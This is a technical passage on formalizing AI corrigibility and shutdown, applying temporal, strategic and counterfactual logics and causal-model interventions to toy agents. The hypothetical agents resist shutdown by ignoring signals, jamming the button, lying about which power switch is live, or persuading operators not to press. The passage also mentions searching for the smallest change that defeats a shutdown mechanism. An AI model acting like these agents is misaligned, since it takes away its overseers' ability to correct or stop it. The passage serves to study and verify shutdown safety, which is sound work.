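The table includes every move the agent's situation allows, even those its program would never choose. The complier could send the command that jams the button, but it never does. All four machines therefore play the same game, and ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is false at Start for all of them. The formula describes the operator's power, and an operator can lack the power to force shutdown on an agent that would comply, or have that power over an agent that would resist.

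The complier would obey a signal, but the operator could not have enforced a shutdown if the agent had resisted. Now suppose engineers seal the button so nobody can jam it, and install a breaker that cuts the agent's power one step after any signal. The table loses the move "jam", and "ignore" now leads to Off. In this *sealed game*, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is true at Start, whichever machine is running. The defier still ignores the signal and shuts off only because it loses power, like the mimic discussed earlier.

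Wang draws the same distinction in general terms, between what agents are disposed not to do and what they are unable to do. A locked door, for example, keeps out even a person who is willing to enter. ATL describes what agents are able to do, while corrigibility concerns what they are willing to do.

Locked doors have their uses, especially if nobody can predict what an agent will do. The requirement

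AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off

means that the operator can enforce a shutdown from every state the system can reach. Establishing it takes no knowledge of the agent's program, only a correct list of the moves available to it. A program can check an ATL formula in time proportional to the size of the game and the length of the formula. But passing the check is evidence of good containment, and an agent that was corrigible in a badly designed building would fail.

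### Fixing the agent's policy

We can make the formula depend on the agent by deleting every move its policy would not choose. The complier then has only "leave alone" at Start and only "obey" at Signal. The agent no longer has choices, so the operator is in effect the only player.

Fixing the agent's policy removes most of what ATL adds to branching time. Alur and colleagues point out that an ordinary transition system is a game with one player, in which the two strategic quantifiers coincide with E and A. ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off therefore means the same as EF off. It is true at Start for the complier and the persuader, and false for the defier and the blocker. It holds for the persuader because "reach" is still one of the operator's moves in the state Talked, even if the operator will never choose it.

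ATL keeps an advantage over CTL if there is a third player. In the last section, a defier with an unreliable power supply satisfied AG EF off because its power might fail. If a third player called "nature" controls whether the power fails, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is false of this machine, since the operator cannot make the power fail.

However, the complier with a rare memory fault now fails too, because nature could corrupt its memory after every press. Alur and colleagues handle such cases with *fairness constraints*, which exclude runs on which a player neglects certain moves forever. One of their examples assumes that a communication channel won't return wrong acknowledgements forever. Here, we could assume that if the operator presses infinitely often, nature does not corrupt the memory after every press. If the fault wears off each time, an operator who keeps pressing will then succeed with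 the complier. The defier still fails, unless we also assume that its power must fail at some point.

This distinguishes two machines that no CTL formula about r, p and off can. But it guarantees only that shutdown happens eventually, and the modeller has to decide which of nature's moves to treat as accidents.

### Naming the policy in the formula

Instead of editing the game by hand, we can write the agent's policy into the formula. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2005), in *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning*, extend ATL with names for strategies and an operator C. They call the result *counterfactual ATL*. The formula

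C_i(σ, φ)

means "if player i committed to strategy σ, φ would be true". A strategy here is *memoryless*, so it picks a move on the basis of the current state alone. The truth condition has two steps:

1. Take the game M and delete every transition in which player i makes a move other than the one σ prescribes. All the states remain. Call the new game M†σ.
2. C_i(σ, φ) is true in a state of M if and only if φ is true in the same state of M†σ.

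"Given the agent's policy σ, if the operator reaches for the button, the agent goes off" then becomes

C_agent(σ, AG(r → AX off))

Let σ be the complier's policy. Step 1 deletes "talk" and "jam" from Start and "ignore" from Signal, so no run from Start reaches Talked, Jammed or Dead press. Among the states still reachable, r is true only in Signal, and the only remaining move from Signal leads to Off. The formula is therefore true at Start.

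The formula is false for the defier's policy, because the only move left at Signal is "ignore", which leads back to Open. It is also false for the blocker's policy, because the operator can reach for the button and end up in Dead press, where r is true and the next state is not off. It is true for the persuader, which obeys. G(r → X off) gave the same results when we checked it on all runs, but we needed a separate model for each machine. Here one game covers all four machines, and the strategy that σ names represents the agent's disposition.

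The operator's power also depends on σ. If σ is the complier's policy, C_agent(σ, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off) is true at Start even though ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off alone is false. Van der Hoek and colleagues give a similar example, in which three agents control a rocket that can take cargo from London to Paris. Two of them cannot guarantee that the cargo arrives, because the third might work against them, but they can if the third commits to doing nothing.

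As with module checking, deleting moves can't create a new violation of AG(p → AX off). An engineer can therefore verify the formula once for the sealed game, before anyone trains the agent, and it will hold whatever policy the agent adopts.

### Comparing talk with silence

Counterfactual ATL can also distinguish the operator whom the agent talked out of pressing the button from the one who never intended to press it, which no hyperproperty can do.

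A game contains the agent's silent move even if the agent never makes it. Let *quiet* be the complier's policy and *talk* the persuader's. Let ω be the operator's strategy, and consider

C_operator(ω, C_agent(quiet, AF p) ∧ C_agent(talk, AG ¬p))

This means that, for an operator who follows ω, the signal would arrive if the agent kept quiet and would never arrive if it talked. The first operator reaches for the button in Open but waits in Talked, so the formula is true. The second waits in both states, so AF p is false under *quiet* and the whole formula is false. (Because strategies are memoryless, the operator can respond differently to talk and silence only if Open and Talked are separate states.)

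As before, the modeller has to specify how the operator would respond to a silence that never occurs, here by supplying ω.

Another limitation of C is that, in C_i(σ, φ), φ may not mention any other strategy of player i, because the moves that strategy would need may no longer exist. Once we have supposed that the operator always waits, we can't ask what would have happened if the operator had reached at step 5. We have to return to the original game and name a different strategy from the start. Since a memoryless strategy can't count steps, the states would also have to record the time.

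### An agent that changes the game

So far, the agent has had only the moves the modeller thought of, but a capable agent might find another way to disable its button. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) extends ATL with formulas of the form [π]φ, which are true if φ would be true after a change π to the game. A change can redirect an arrow, alter which facts are true in a state or add a state.

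A small change to a system can change what an agent can enforce. In one of their examples, two agents each choose between actions a and b, and the system leaves its current state only if they choose the same action. Neither agent can keep the system in that state on its own. Redirecting the transition for "both choose a" back to the same state lets the first agent keep the system there by always choosing a.

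In the sealed game, the operator could enforce a shutdown. If we redirect just the arrow for "reach" from Open to Dead press, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off becomes false at Start, so the operator can no longer enforce a shutdown from there.

Galimullin and colleagues also consider how hard it is to decide whether some change up to a given size would make a formula true. They intend this for repairing faulty systems, but an engineer could use it with the formula ¬⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off to look for the smallest change that would defeat a shutdown mechanism. Checking a given change takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a suitable one exists is NP-complete.

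These changes are not moves by any player. We can therefore use a formula with [π] to show that a mechanism is easy to disable, but not whether an agent is disposed to disable it. To capture that disposition, we would have to model the change as a move, as we did with "jam", and specify the agent's policy.

### Strategies that a player can't take back

In ATL, a player who adopts a strategy can still abandon it. In *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga illustrate this with an agent that can use a shared resource only once. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is supposed to mean that the agent can ensure it always has access. The formula is true in ATL, but only because the agent can keep its access by never using the resource.

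Human correction can have the same defect. An agent might accept one edit to its goals from the operator and refuse all later ones. The formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X edit, where "edit" means a successful edit, is still true, because the operator can keep the ability to edit forever by never using it. This is harmless for a shutdown button, which only needs to work once, but not for correction in general.

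Ågotnes and colleagues respond by changing the meaning of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. Once the players in A choose a strategy, the rest of the formula applies to a game from which their other moves are gone, as in counterfactual ATL. The formula about edits is then false, since an operator committed to never editing can't edit. They prove that ordinary ATL cannot express ability in this sense. For our purpose there is a simpler remedy within ATL:

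AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩X edit

This covers every state the system can reach, including those after the first edit, so the agent that accepts only one edit fails.

If all the players commit irrevocably, only one run remains. Ågotnes and colleagues observe that the strategic quantifiers then make no difference, so the formula reduces to an LTL formula about that run. If the operator has committed to waiting, that run is the quiet run, and the same-run argument applies again.

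*Strategy logic* goes further and treats strategies as things that a formula can quantify over and assign to players. Writing x for a strategy of the operator and y for a strategy of the agent, we can distinguish

∃x ∀y: the operator has one strategy that works against every policy of the agent

from

∀y ∃x: for every policy of the agent, the operator has some strategy that works against it.

In the two-button game with simultaneous choices, the first is false and the second is true, since for any fixed jamming policy there is a button that the agent doesn't jam. However, Galimullin and colleagues report that checking strategy logic for players with memory is "non-elementary", meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time. A restricted version of the logic can be checked in polynomial time.

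### Knowing which strategy works

An operator can use a strategy of the second kind only if they know the agent's policy. The same problem arises in ATL if the operator doesn't know the current state.

Suppose an agent has two power switches and has secretly disconnected one of them. If the operator touches the dead switch, the agent locks the live one. The operator can enforce a shutdown by using the live switch first, so ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is true whichever switch that is. But an operator who can't tell which switch is live has no reliable way to turn the agent off.

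Some logics for players with limited information count an agent as able to enforce an outcome even when it cannot tell which action would do so. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) describes an agent that wants p to be false at the next step. The agent must choose action b in one state and action a in another, but it cannot tell the two states apart. Under the definition used there, the formula saying that the agent can make p false still holds, because a suitable action exists in each state.

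That definition is too permissive for a shutdown button. We should require a single strategy that prescribes the same move in any situations the operator can't distinguish, and that works in all of them. *Explicit Strategies and Quantification for ATL with Incomplete Information and Probabilistic Games* (Schnoor, 2010) develops a language for strategies of this kind, which players with incomplete information can both identify and follow. No such strategy exists for the two power switches. One would exist if touching the dead switch had no consequences, because the operator could try both.

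The stricter requirement makes checking much harder. Alur and colleagues show that when players see only part of the state, the problem is undecidable in general, so no program can solve it for every game. They identify a special case that a program can decide in exponential time.

Knowledge matters for corrigibility because an agent can weaken its operator without removing any of the operator's moves. Suppose the agent lies about which switch is live and the operator believes it. The switches still work, so ordinary ATL gives the same result as if the agent had told the truth. The stricter requirement can distinguish the two cases if the model represents what the operator learns from the agent's report, since the operator would learn which switch to use only from an honest one. This captures part of Soares and colleagues' condition that a corrigible agent not attempt to deceive its programmers,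 but it misses failed attempts, because a lie that the operator sees through leaves the operator's power intact.

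## Counterfactual conditionals over runs

Counterfactual ATL can express what would be true if a player adopted a different strategy, but it is awkward for questions about a single step, such as what would have happened if the signal had arrived at step 5. The answer to such a question is a *counterfactual conditional*, a sentence of the form "if A were the case, B would be", written A □→ B.

### The Stalnaker-Lewis truth condition

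Knowing whether A and B are actually true isn't enough to determine whether A □→ B is true. Stalnaker illustrates this in *A Theory of Conditionals* with the baseball player Willie Mays. Someone may know whether Mays played in the American League and whether he hit four hundred without knowing whether he would have hit four hundred if he had played there. Similarly, p and off are false throughout the quiet run for both the complier and the defier, but only the complier would have shut down if a signal had arrived.

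To evaluate A □→ B, we look at the situations most similar to the actual one in which A is true, and check whether B is true there too. Stalnaker assumed that there is always exactly one such situation. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, defends a more general theory, which allows several situations to tie and allows for cases where there is always a still more similar one. On this theory, A □→ B is true if and only if

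1. A is true in no candidate situation, or
2. there is a candidate situation S in which A is true, and B is true in S and in every situation with A that is at least as similar to the actual one as S is.

A counterfactual conditional differs from the *material* conditional, the ordinary "if A, then B" of logic, which is true whenever A is actually false. It also differs from the *strict* conditional, which requires B to be true in every possible situation where A is true. The formula AG(p → AX off) is a strict conditional because it requires shutdown after every signal on every branch.

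A strict conditional stays true if we strengthen its antecedent, but a counterfactual can become false. If every signal leads to shutdown, then so does every signal that arrives just before a stray particle corrupts the agent's memory. The complier with a rare memory fault, however, would shut down if a signal arrived, but not if a particle also corrupted its memory. The most similar runs with a signal contain no fault, so the stronger antecedent requires us to consider less similar runs. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025), which applies this semantics to systems of several agents, accordingly notes that no universal modality combined with an ordinary conditional can express a counterfactual.

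The counterfactual can therefore distinguish this complier from the defier with an unreliable power supply, which CTL cannot do. It can do so if the labels record faults and power failures and we count a run with such an accident as less similar to the quiet run than one without. The most similar run with a signal then ends in shutdown for the complier but not for the defier.

### How to compare infinite runs

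*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) combines these conditionals with temporal logic. Its situations are runs, and the *universe* is the set of candidate runs, such as all the runs a given system can produce. To compare runs, we choose some facts to track and, for each run, list every difference from the actual run in those facts, along with the step where it occurs. One run is at least as similar to the actual run as another if every difference on its list is also on the other's list.

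Their main example is an elevator that moves between three floors. They track its movements up and down but not the floors it reaches, because the movements determine the floors. For the shutdown button, we can likewise track r and let it determine p and off.

Some runs are incomparable. For example, if the operator reaches for the button only at step 1 in one run and only at step 2 in another, neither run's list of differences contains the other's. Lewis's theory assumes that we can always compare two situations, and Finkbeiner and Siber show that its truth condition gives wrong results when we can't.

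The machine that ignores signals but switches itself off at step 3 illustrates the problem. Suppose nobody presses its button, and consider the claim that if a signal had ever arrived, the machine would have been off one step later:

F p □→ F(p ∧ X off)

This should be false, because the machine would have ignored a signal at step 1. But clause 2 requires only one suitable run S, and the run with a single press at step 2 qualifies because the machine is off at step 3 and no other run with a signal is at least as similar to the actual one.

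Finkbeiner and Siber therefore define a "Universal Would", which strengthens clause 2. For *every* run R with A, there must be a run S with A that is at least as similar to the actual run as R is, and B must be true in S and in every run with A that is at least as similar as S. The run with a single press at step 1 now makes the claim false. If all runs are comparable, the new operator is equivalent to the old one. From here on, □→ stands for the universal version.

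The condition is more complicated because there isn't always a set of most similar runs. Suppose the operator had eventually started pressing the defier's button at every step and never stopped. Starting at step 11 changes less than starting at step 10, starting at step 12 changes less still, and so on forever. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems*, avoid this with a modified measure of similarity that guarantees a most similar run. Finkbeiner and Siber object that the modified measure counts far too many runs as most similar. *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024) builds on their extension of Lewis's theory to define causes without assuming that a most similar run exists.

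### What a program can check

Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a program can decide whether at least one run satisfies a given formula of their logic, and whether a particular run does. Both results require that the universe and the similarity measure can be described in QPTL, an extension of LTL that can also express properties such as "b is true at some odd-numbered step".

The program needs a finite description of a run to check it, so the method covers runs made of a finite opening followed by a loop that repeats forever. The quiet run is a simple case, since its loop is a single step at which r, p and off are all false.

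The program then translates each conditional into quantifiers over runs, much like those of HyperLTL. For A □→ B, the translation begins "for every run with A, there is a run with A that is at least as similar". The program fixes the actual run and passes the result to a model-checking procedure for HyperQPTL, which extends QPTL with quantifiers over runs. The worst-case running time is non-elementary, as for strategy logic, so Finkbeiner and Siber suggest that fragments based on LTL may be more practical.

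### The complier and the defier when nobody presses

We can now replace the arrow in the original candidate formula with a counterfactual:

G(p □→ X off)

The requirement is that at every step, if the signal arrived then, the agent would be off at the next step. Its formula puts the temporal operator G ("at every step") in front of a counterfactual, which Finkbeiner and Siber's logic does not allow. But *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* defines the truth of a counterfactual at any position in a run, which is enough to interpret G.

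Let the universe contain all runs of the machine we are testing, including those with a press. Here is how to evaluate the formula on the complier's quiet run at step 5:

1. Find the runs in which p is true at step 5. There is only one, because an earlier press would already have shut the complier down, and the operator can't press the button after a shutdown.
2. Check whether off is true at step 6 of that run. It is, so the conditional is true at step 5.

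The same reasoning applies to all the other steps from step 1 on. At step 0 no signal can arrive, so the conditional is vacuously true. The whole formula is therefore true of the complier's quiet run.

The defier has many runs with a signal at step 5, since the operator can press its button repeatedly. The run most similar to the quiet run is the one with a single press at step 5, because all the others include that press and differ from the quiet run in other ways too. The defier is still working at step 6 of that run, so the conditional is false at step 5 and the formula is false of the defier's quiet run.

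The two quiet runs have identical labels, but the same-run argument doesn't apply, because the truth of this formula depends on the universe as well as on the run. Coenen and colleagues prove a related result about causes. They describe a system that always produces an output, and a larger system in which one input prevents it. Both can produce the same run, in which the input is absent and the output occurs, but the absence of the input is a cause of the output only in the larger system. No trace property can express this difference, because every run of the smaller system is also a run of the larger one.

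Finkbeiner and Siber's logic does contain a formula that gives the same results on the quiet run:

F p □→ G(p → X off)

The conditional "if a signal had ever arrived, the agent would have been off one step after it" tests only the actual press when a signal does arrive, because the most similar run with a signal is then the actual one. It is therefore true of a run in which the operator of the machine with the timer happens to press at step 2. G(p □→ X off) is false of that run because it also covers a press at step 1.

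Counterfactuals can also express the requirement that the press *cause* the shutdown. One commenter on Byrnes's post thought sequences of events could not capture this. If the operator presses at step 2, we can ask whether the agent would still have been off at step 3 without the press. The complier would have been running, but the machine with the timer would still have been off. Coenen and colleagues use the same test to expose a faulty arbiter, a device that is supposed to grant access to a shared resource on request. The faulty one grants access to each user in turn, so removing a request from the run does not change the grant.

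G(p □→ X off) formalizes the simple analysis of dispositions, so it has the same counterexamples, finks and mimics. For example, the formula is true of a system that would defy a shutdown command but is connected to a breaker that turns it off anyway.

### Vacuous truth again

The blocker jams its button on every run, so p is never true. If the counterfactual is evaluated over only the machine's own runs, p □→ X off is vacuously true at every step, and the blocker satisfies the formula.

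By the definitions used here, the blocker is obedient, so this result is correct, but only by luck. A *double blocker*, which jams its button and also has no shutdown routine, would satisfy the formula too. The formula can still be vacuously true, but now only if the signal is absent from every candidate run, not just the actual one.

Lewis also has a "might" conditional, ◇→, which can detect the problem. As Finkbeiner and Siber point out, this conditional is never vacuously true, because it requires at least one candidate in which the antecedent is true. The formula

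p ◇→ p

looks trivial ("if a signal arrived, a signal might arrive"), but it is false of the blocker at every step. It works like the half of the CTL formula that required a signal to be possible. It still doesn't determine what either blocker would do if a signal got through.

To find that out, we have to add runs that the blocker's model does not allow. In one such run, the jam fails at step 5. In another, the agent never jams the button. The results are as follows:

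| Machine | Only the machine's own runs | Runs with a working button added |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | True | True |
| Defier | False | False |
| Blocker | True, vacuously | True |
| Double blocker | True, vacuously | False |

For the last column, we assume that each agent responds to a signal in the added runs as its program specifies. If we let runs depart from the model in other ways, we have to decide which departures are small.

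### Which departures are small?

If every sequence of labels is a candidate and we track all three facts, the complier fails. One candidate has a signal at step 5 and no shutdown, so it differs from the quiet run only at step 5. In a run where the complier shuts down, off is true at every later step, which adds infinitely many differences. The most similar run with a signal is therefore one in which the complier ignores it.

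Kit Fine raised the same objection to Lewis's theory. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where the signal fades in the wire is much more like ours than a world destroyed by war, so the theory seems to make the conditional false.

*Counterfactuals and temporal direction* considers requiring the most similar worlds to obey the laws of nature without exception, which would rule out a signal that vanishes for no reason. But if the laws are deterministic, two worlds that both obey them are alike either at all times or at none. A world that obeyed the laws of nature and in which Nixon pressed the button would therefore differ from ours at every earlier time.

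Lewis instead allows a "small miracle", a slight and local violation of the actual laws. A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain just before he presses the button, and everything then follows the laws. To make this the most similar world, Lewis ranks four considerations, from most to least important:

1. avoid large, widespread violations of the laws;
2. maximise the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly;
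3. avoid even small violations;
4. make the worlds approximately alike elsewhere, which counts for little or nothing.

A second small miracle could stop the signal in the wire, but the world would still not match the actual one exactly. Nixon would remember pressing the button, his fingerprints would be on it, and a tape would have recorded the click. Removing every trace would take a large and widespread miracle, so the most similar world is one with a single small miracle, in which the holocaust happens.

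The same reasoning gives the right result for a real shutdown button, because a press leaves traces, such as fingerprints or memories, even if the agent ignores it. But our model has only three basic facts, and none of them records such traces. If the complier ignores a signal at step 5, its run matches the quiet run perfectly from step 6 onwards. Lewis ranks perfect match above avoiding a small violation, so his ranking selects the run in which the complier ignores the signal.

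Lewis accepts that his account gives the past no special role in very simple worlds, such as one containing a single atom. Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, argues that it also fails in many ordinary cases involving irreversible processes. Whether or not Elga is right about the real world, anyone working with a small model has to build in the priority of the past explicitly.

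### Backtracking and the persuader

The persuader example also raises a question about the past. Suppose the persuader gives its speech at step 0 and the operator never reaches for the button. In the most similar run where the operator reaches for it at step 5, did the speech fail, or did the persuader never give it?

In a similar case from Lewis, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel. One could therefore argue that if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. This argument *backtracks*, because it changes the past to explain how the supposition came true. Lewis thinks that some contexts permit backtracking, but that we normally keep the past fixed and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride. By the same standard, we suppose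 that the persuader gave its speech and that a small miracle in the operator's brain made the operator reach for the button anyway.

The persuader would shut down in either case, but a *stubborn persuader* treats any press after its speech as a mistake and ignores it, although it would have obeyed if it had never spoken. It would therefore have ignored the press if we evaluate the counterfactual without backtracking, and obeyed if we allow backtracking. An operator deciding whether to press the button needs the answer without backtracking, because the agent has already spoken.

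Backtracking can also make a defier seem obedient. Khoo's *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited* describes Smith, who stands on the roof of a twenty-storey building with only concrete below. Smith climbs down safely, and a friend remarks that if he had jumped, he would have died. A bystander replies that Smith is rational and would have jumped only if there had been a net, so he would have lived.

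Suppose that an operator presses the defier's button only when an alarm sounds, and that whatever sets off the alarm also crashes the defier one step later. By the bystander's reasoning, the defier would have been off if the operator had pressed the button, even though the press would have done nothing. If the universe contains only the model's own runs, the formula always gives this result, because every run with a press also contains the crash. To avoid it, we must add a run in which the operator presses the button without an alarm.

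People's judgments about such cases also depend on what they consider first. Khoo reports an experiment in which event A caused B and C, and either B or C was enough to cause D. Participants rated whether D would have occurred without B, on a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes). The average rating was 0.5 among those who answered this question first and 0 among those who had first considered whether A would have occurred without B. A specification should therefore fix the intended reading rather than rely on readers' sense of "would".

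One way to do so is to combine conditionals with branching time. Thomason and Gupta (1980) start from Stalnaker's idea of a *selection function*, which takes a world and an antecedent and picks out the world as it would be if the antecedent were true. *Temporal necessity and the conditional* (1990) describes the principle behind their theory as *Past Predominance*, under which past similarities and differences take priority over future ones when we compare alternative histories.

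On a computation tree, Past Predominance suggests going back along the actual run to the latest point from which A can still come true, and considering the branches that leave the run there. Khoo discusses the same rule for choosing the branch point. To evaluate p □→ X off at step 5 of the complier's quiet run, we branch off just after step 4. What happens after the press no longer affects which branch is most similar, so a run in which the complier ignores the signal doesn't count as more similar because it matches the quiet run later.

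For the persuader, the answer depends on which branches the tree contains. If a persuaded operator can still press the button, the latest branch point comes after the speech, so there is no need to backtrack. If the tree has no branch with a press after the speech, we have to go back to step 0 and suppose that the agent kept quiet. If the tree has no branch where the agent keeps quiet either, the conditional is vacuously true.

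The branch point alone doesn't rule out rare accidents. The complier with a memory fault has two branches with a signal at step 5, one with the fault and one without, and both leave the quiet run at the same point. We also need a rule for choosing the branch with fewer faults.

### One system or several?

Finkbeiner and Siber evaluate their conditionals on single runs and leave open how to apply them to a whole system. One option is to require every run to satisfy the conditional. The other is to compare different systems, perhaps drawing on earlier work on *mutations*, which are deliberate changes to a system's model.

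For obedience, checking G(p □→ X off) on every run of a system, with those runs as the universe, gives the same result as checking the original formula G(p → X off) on them. If a run contains a signal, the most similar run with that signal is the run itself, so the conditional is true only if the agent shuts down on that run. And if the agent shuts down after every signal on every run, it also does so on the most similar ones. The complier with a rare memory fault therefore fails again, because the fault occurs on one of its runs. It passed the counterfactual test earlier only because we evaluated the formula on a run where the fault didn't happen.

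Non-influence requires comparing different systems. Let s again be the fact that the agent has spoken, and consider, at step 0,

¬s □→ F r

The conditional "if the agent had kept quiet, the operator would eventually have reached for the button" should be true of an operator whom the persuader talked out of pressing it, and false of one who never intended to press. But the persuader speaks on every run, so if we consider only its own runs, there are none where it keeps quiet, and the conditional is vacuously true of both operators. The opposite conditional, ¬s □→ G ¬r, which says that the operator would never have reached for the button if the agent had kept quiet, is also vacuously true of both.

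As with HyperLTL, the silent runs have to come from outside the persuader's model, in this case from a second system that has the same operator, button and wire but an agent that stays silent.

Corrigibility therefore needs the option that compares systems. For obedience, the other option adds nothing that ordinary model checking doesn't already cover. Non-influence is about the difference an agent's policy makes, and no run of the agent shows what would happen under another policy.

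The comparison must not change too much of the machine's program. If we replaced the double blocker with a complier to see what would happen if a signal got through, we would learn only that the complier shuts down. We should instead change only the double blocker's opening move, so that it leaves the button alone. The signal then arrives, and the machine ignores it.

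## Interventions in causal models

To find out what the double blocker would do with a working button, we changed its opening move by hand and left the rest of the system alone. In causal models, this operation is called an *intervention*.

### Structural equations and do()

A *structural causal model* describes a system by variables and equations. Something outside the model determines the values of the *exogenous* variables, possibly at random. Every other variable has an equation that gives its value for each combination of values of the variables it depends on. Here is the shutdown button as a causal model, cut down to a single chance to press, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

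- w (exogenous): the operator intends to press the button;
- r := w, or 0 if the agent talks the operator out of it;
- p := r, or 0 if the agent jams the button;
- off := p, or 0 if the agent ignores signals.

The sign := gives each equation a direction, so a signal can switch the agent off, but switching the agent off doesn't send a signal. The agent's policy determines whether it talks, jams the signal or ignores it. Carey and Everitt leave an agent's decisions without equations until someone specifies a policy, so one model can represent many agents.

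The intervention do(p = 1) replaces the equation for p with the constant 1 and keeps all the other equations. On the quiet run, w, r and p are all 0. After the intervention, w and r are still 0, but the signal arrives anyway. The complier then shuts down and the defier keeps running, because their equations for off differ.

This result can't be vacuous, because the equation for off gives a value for p = 1 even if p is never 1. With counterfactuals over runs, the ranking of runs determines whether to backtrack and whether to add faults. The intervention never backtracks, because it changes nothing upstream of p. It also leaves the exogenous variables alone, so it adds no memory faults or power cuts if the model treats them as exogenous. A signal that appears on the wire although nobody touched the button is a small miracle in Lewis's sense, and the modeller chooses where it happens.

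### Obedience under intervention

Carey and Everitt define obedience with an intervention. In their model the agent makes a first decision, the human then requests shutdown or doesn't, the agent makes a second decision, and the system shuts down or stays on. They write H = 0 for a request to shut down and S = 0 for a shutdown. A policy is *obedient* if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

so that setting the human's request by hand leads to shutdown with certainty. They also define a weaker condition, *obedience on distribution*:

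P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0

This means that the human never actually asks for shutdown while the system stays on.

The first condition implies the second. Given values for the exogenous variables, the equations and the policy determine everything else, so we can consider one assignment of those values at a time. Obedience means that setting H to 0 results in shutdown under every assignment with positive probability. Suppose that under one of these assignments the human requests shutdown without the intervention, so H is already 0. By the principle of *consistency*, setting H to 0 then changes nothing, so the system also shuts down without the intervention. Therefore, there is no assignment with positive probability under which the human requests shutdown and the system stays on.

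The converse fails because an agent can be obedient on distribution but not under intervention. If the human never presses a defier's shutdown button, P(H = 0) is 0, so the defier is obedient on distribution. But if we set H to 0, the defier keeps running, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) is 0 instead of 1. Obedience on distribution is the probabilistic counterpart of G(p → X off), and both are vacuously true when the human never presses the button. Ordinary conditional probability doesn't help, because P(S = 0 | H = 0) is undefined in that case.

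### Which variable to set

How much we learn from an intervention depends on which variable we set. In the model of the shutdown button, we could set the signal (p), the operator's reach (r) or the operator's intention (w). The table shows the state of each machine after each intervention.

| Machine | do(p = 1) | do(r = 1) | do(w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Off | Off | Off |
| Defier | Running | Running | Running |
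| Blocker | Off | Running | Running |
| Double blocker | Running | Running | Running |
| Persuader | Off | Off | Running |

The blocker passes the test if we set the signal p, because doing so bypasses the jammed button. It fails if we set the operator's reach r, because the jam lies between the reach and the signal. Neither intervention catches the persuader, which acts before the operator reaches for the button. The further upstream we intervene, the more of the agent's conduct lies between the intervention and the shutdown.

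Carey and Everitt's H corresponds more closely to r than to p, so the blocker is disobedient on their definition.

Under do(r = 1) alone, the masked complier also fails the test, because a network outage has disabled its button. To distinguish it from the blocker, we can set r to 1 and also set the agent's opening move to "leave the button alone". The blocker then shuts down, which shows that its own move had kept it running. The masked complier keeps running either way, because the outage is exogenous and stays in place.

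Setting w catches the persuader, but it also fails some honest agents. Suppose an operator intends to press the button because of a false alarm, and an honest agent shows that the alarm was false. The operator changes their mind, so the agent fails the test. To tell this agent from the persuader, we have to ask whether the operator *should* have pressed the button.

### Vigilance, caution and what they guarantee

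Carey and Everitt express this as a condition on the human. They write U for the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level, and U_{S=0} for the utility that would result from setting S to 0. The human is *vigilant* if they request shutdown whenever, given the information they have, the expected utility of what lies ahead is lower than that of shutdown. A policy *ensures vigilance* if the human is vigilant with probability 1. A vigilant human may also request shutdown when it isn't needed.

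The expectation depends on the agent's actual policy, not on what the human believes about it. If an agent always reports that everything is fine, its reports carry no information, so a vigilant human has to ask for shutdown if the agent does harm on average. A human who is persuaded to let a harmful agent continue is therefore not vigilant, and the agent's policy fails the condition.

Vigilance and obedience leave one loophole. An agent could take over a city's electricity supply, so that switching it off would cause a blackout. Shutdown would then be worse than letting it run, and a vigilant human wouldn't need to ask for it. Carey and Everitt close the loophole with *caution*, which requires the expected utility of shutdown to be at least 0:

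E[U | do(S = 0)] ≥ 0

They call a policy that meets all three conditions *shutdown instructable* and prove that it is *beneficial*, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least 0. If carrying on would be worse than shutdown given what the human knows, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the utility of shutdown. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as shutdown. The policy therefore does at least as well as shutdown whatever the human knows, and so also on average, and caution guarantees that shutdown is worth at least 0.

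Each condition is needed for this argument, but together they still allow some manipulation. If a persuader's work does more good than harm, its operator has no need to request shutdown and so counts as vigilant despite the persuasion. Carey and Everitt accept this consequence, giving the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. Such an agent could be shutdown instructable, but it would violate the 2015 definition's clause against manipulation.

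A more practical difficulty is that vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function. Anyone who could write that function down could build an agent that maximises it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves and suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits in front of the human, or penalties for large and irreversible side effects. But they expect some existing methods to fall short, because vigilance has to hold with probability 1.

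### Why obedience has to cover requests that never come

Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. This is not enough for corrigibility. In their chatbot example, one policy manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but it is still shutdown aligned because it infers what the user really values and shuts down when it needs to.

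However, the policy fails if the user's values change. For a user who simply wants the chatbot to obey, the policy has an expected utility of −1, while shutdown would give 0. Carey and Everitt generalize this point using Alexander Turner's notion of *non-obstruction*. A policy is non-obstructive for a given range of changes to the human's values and behaviour if it would do at least as well as shutdown after any of them. Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

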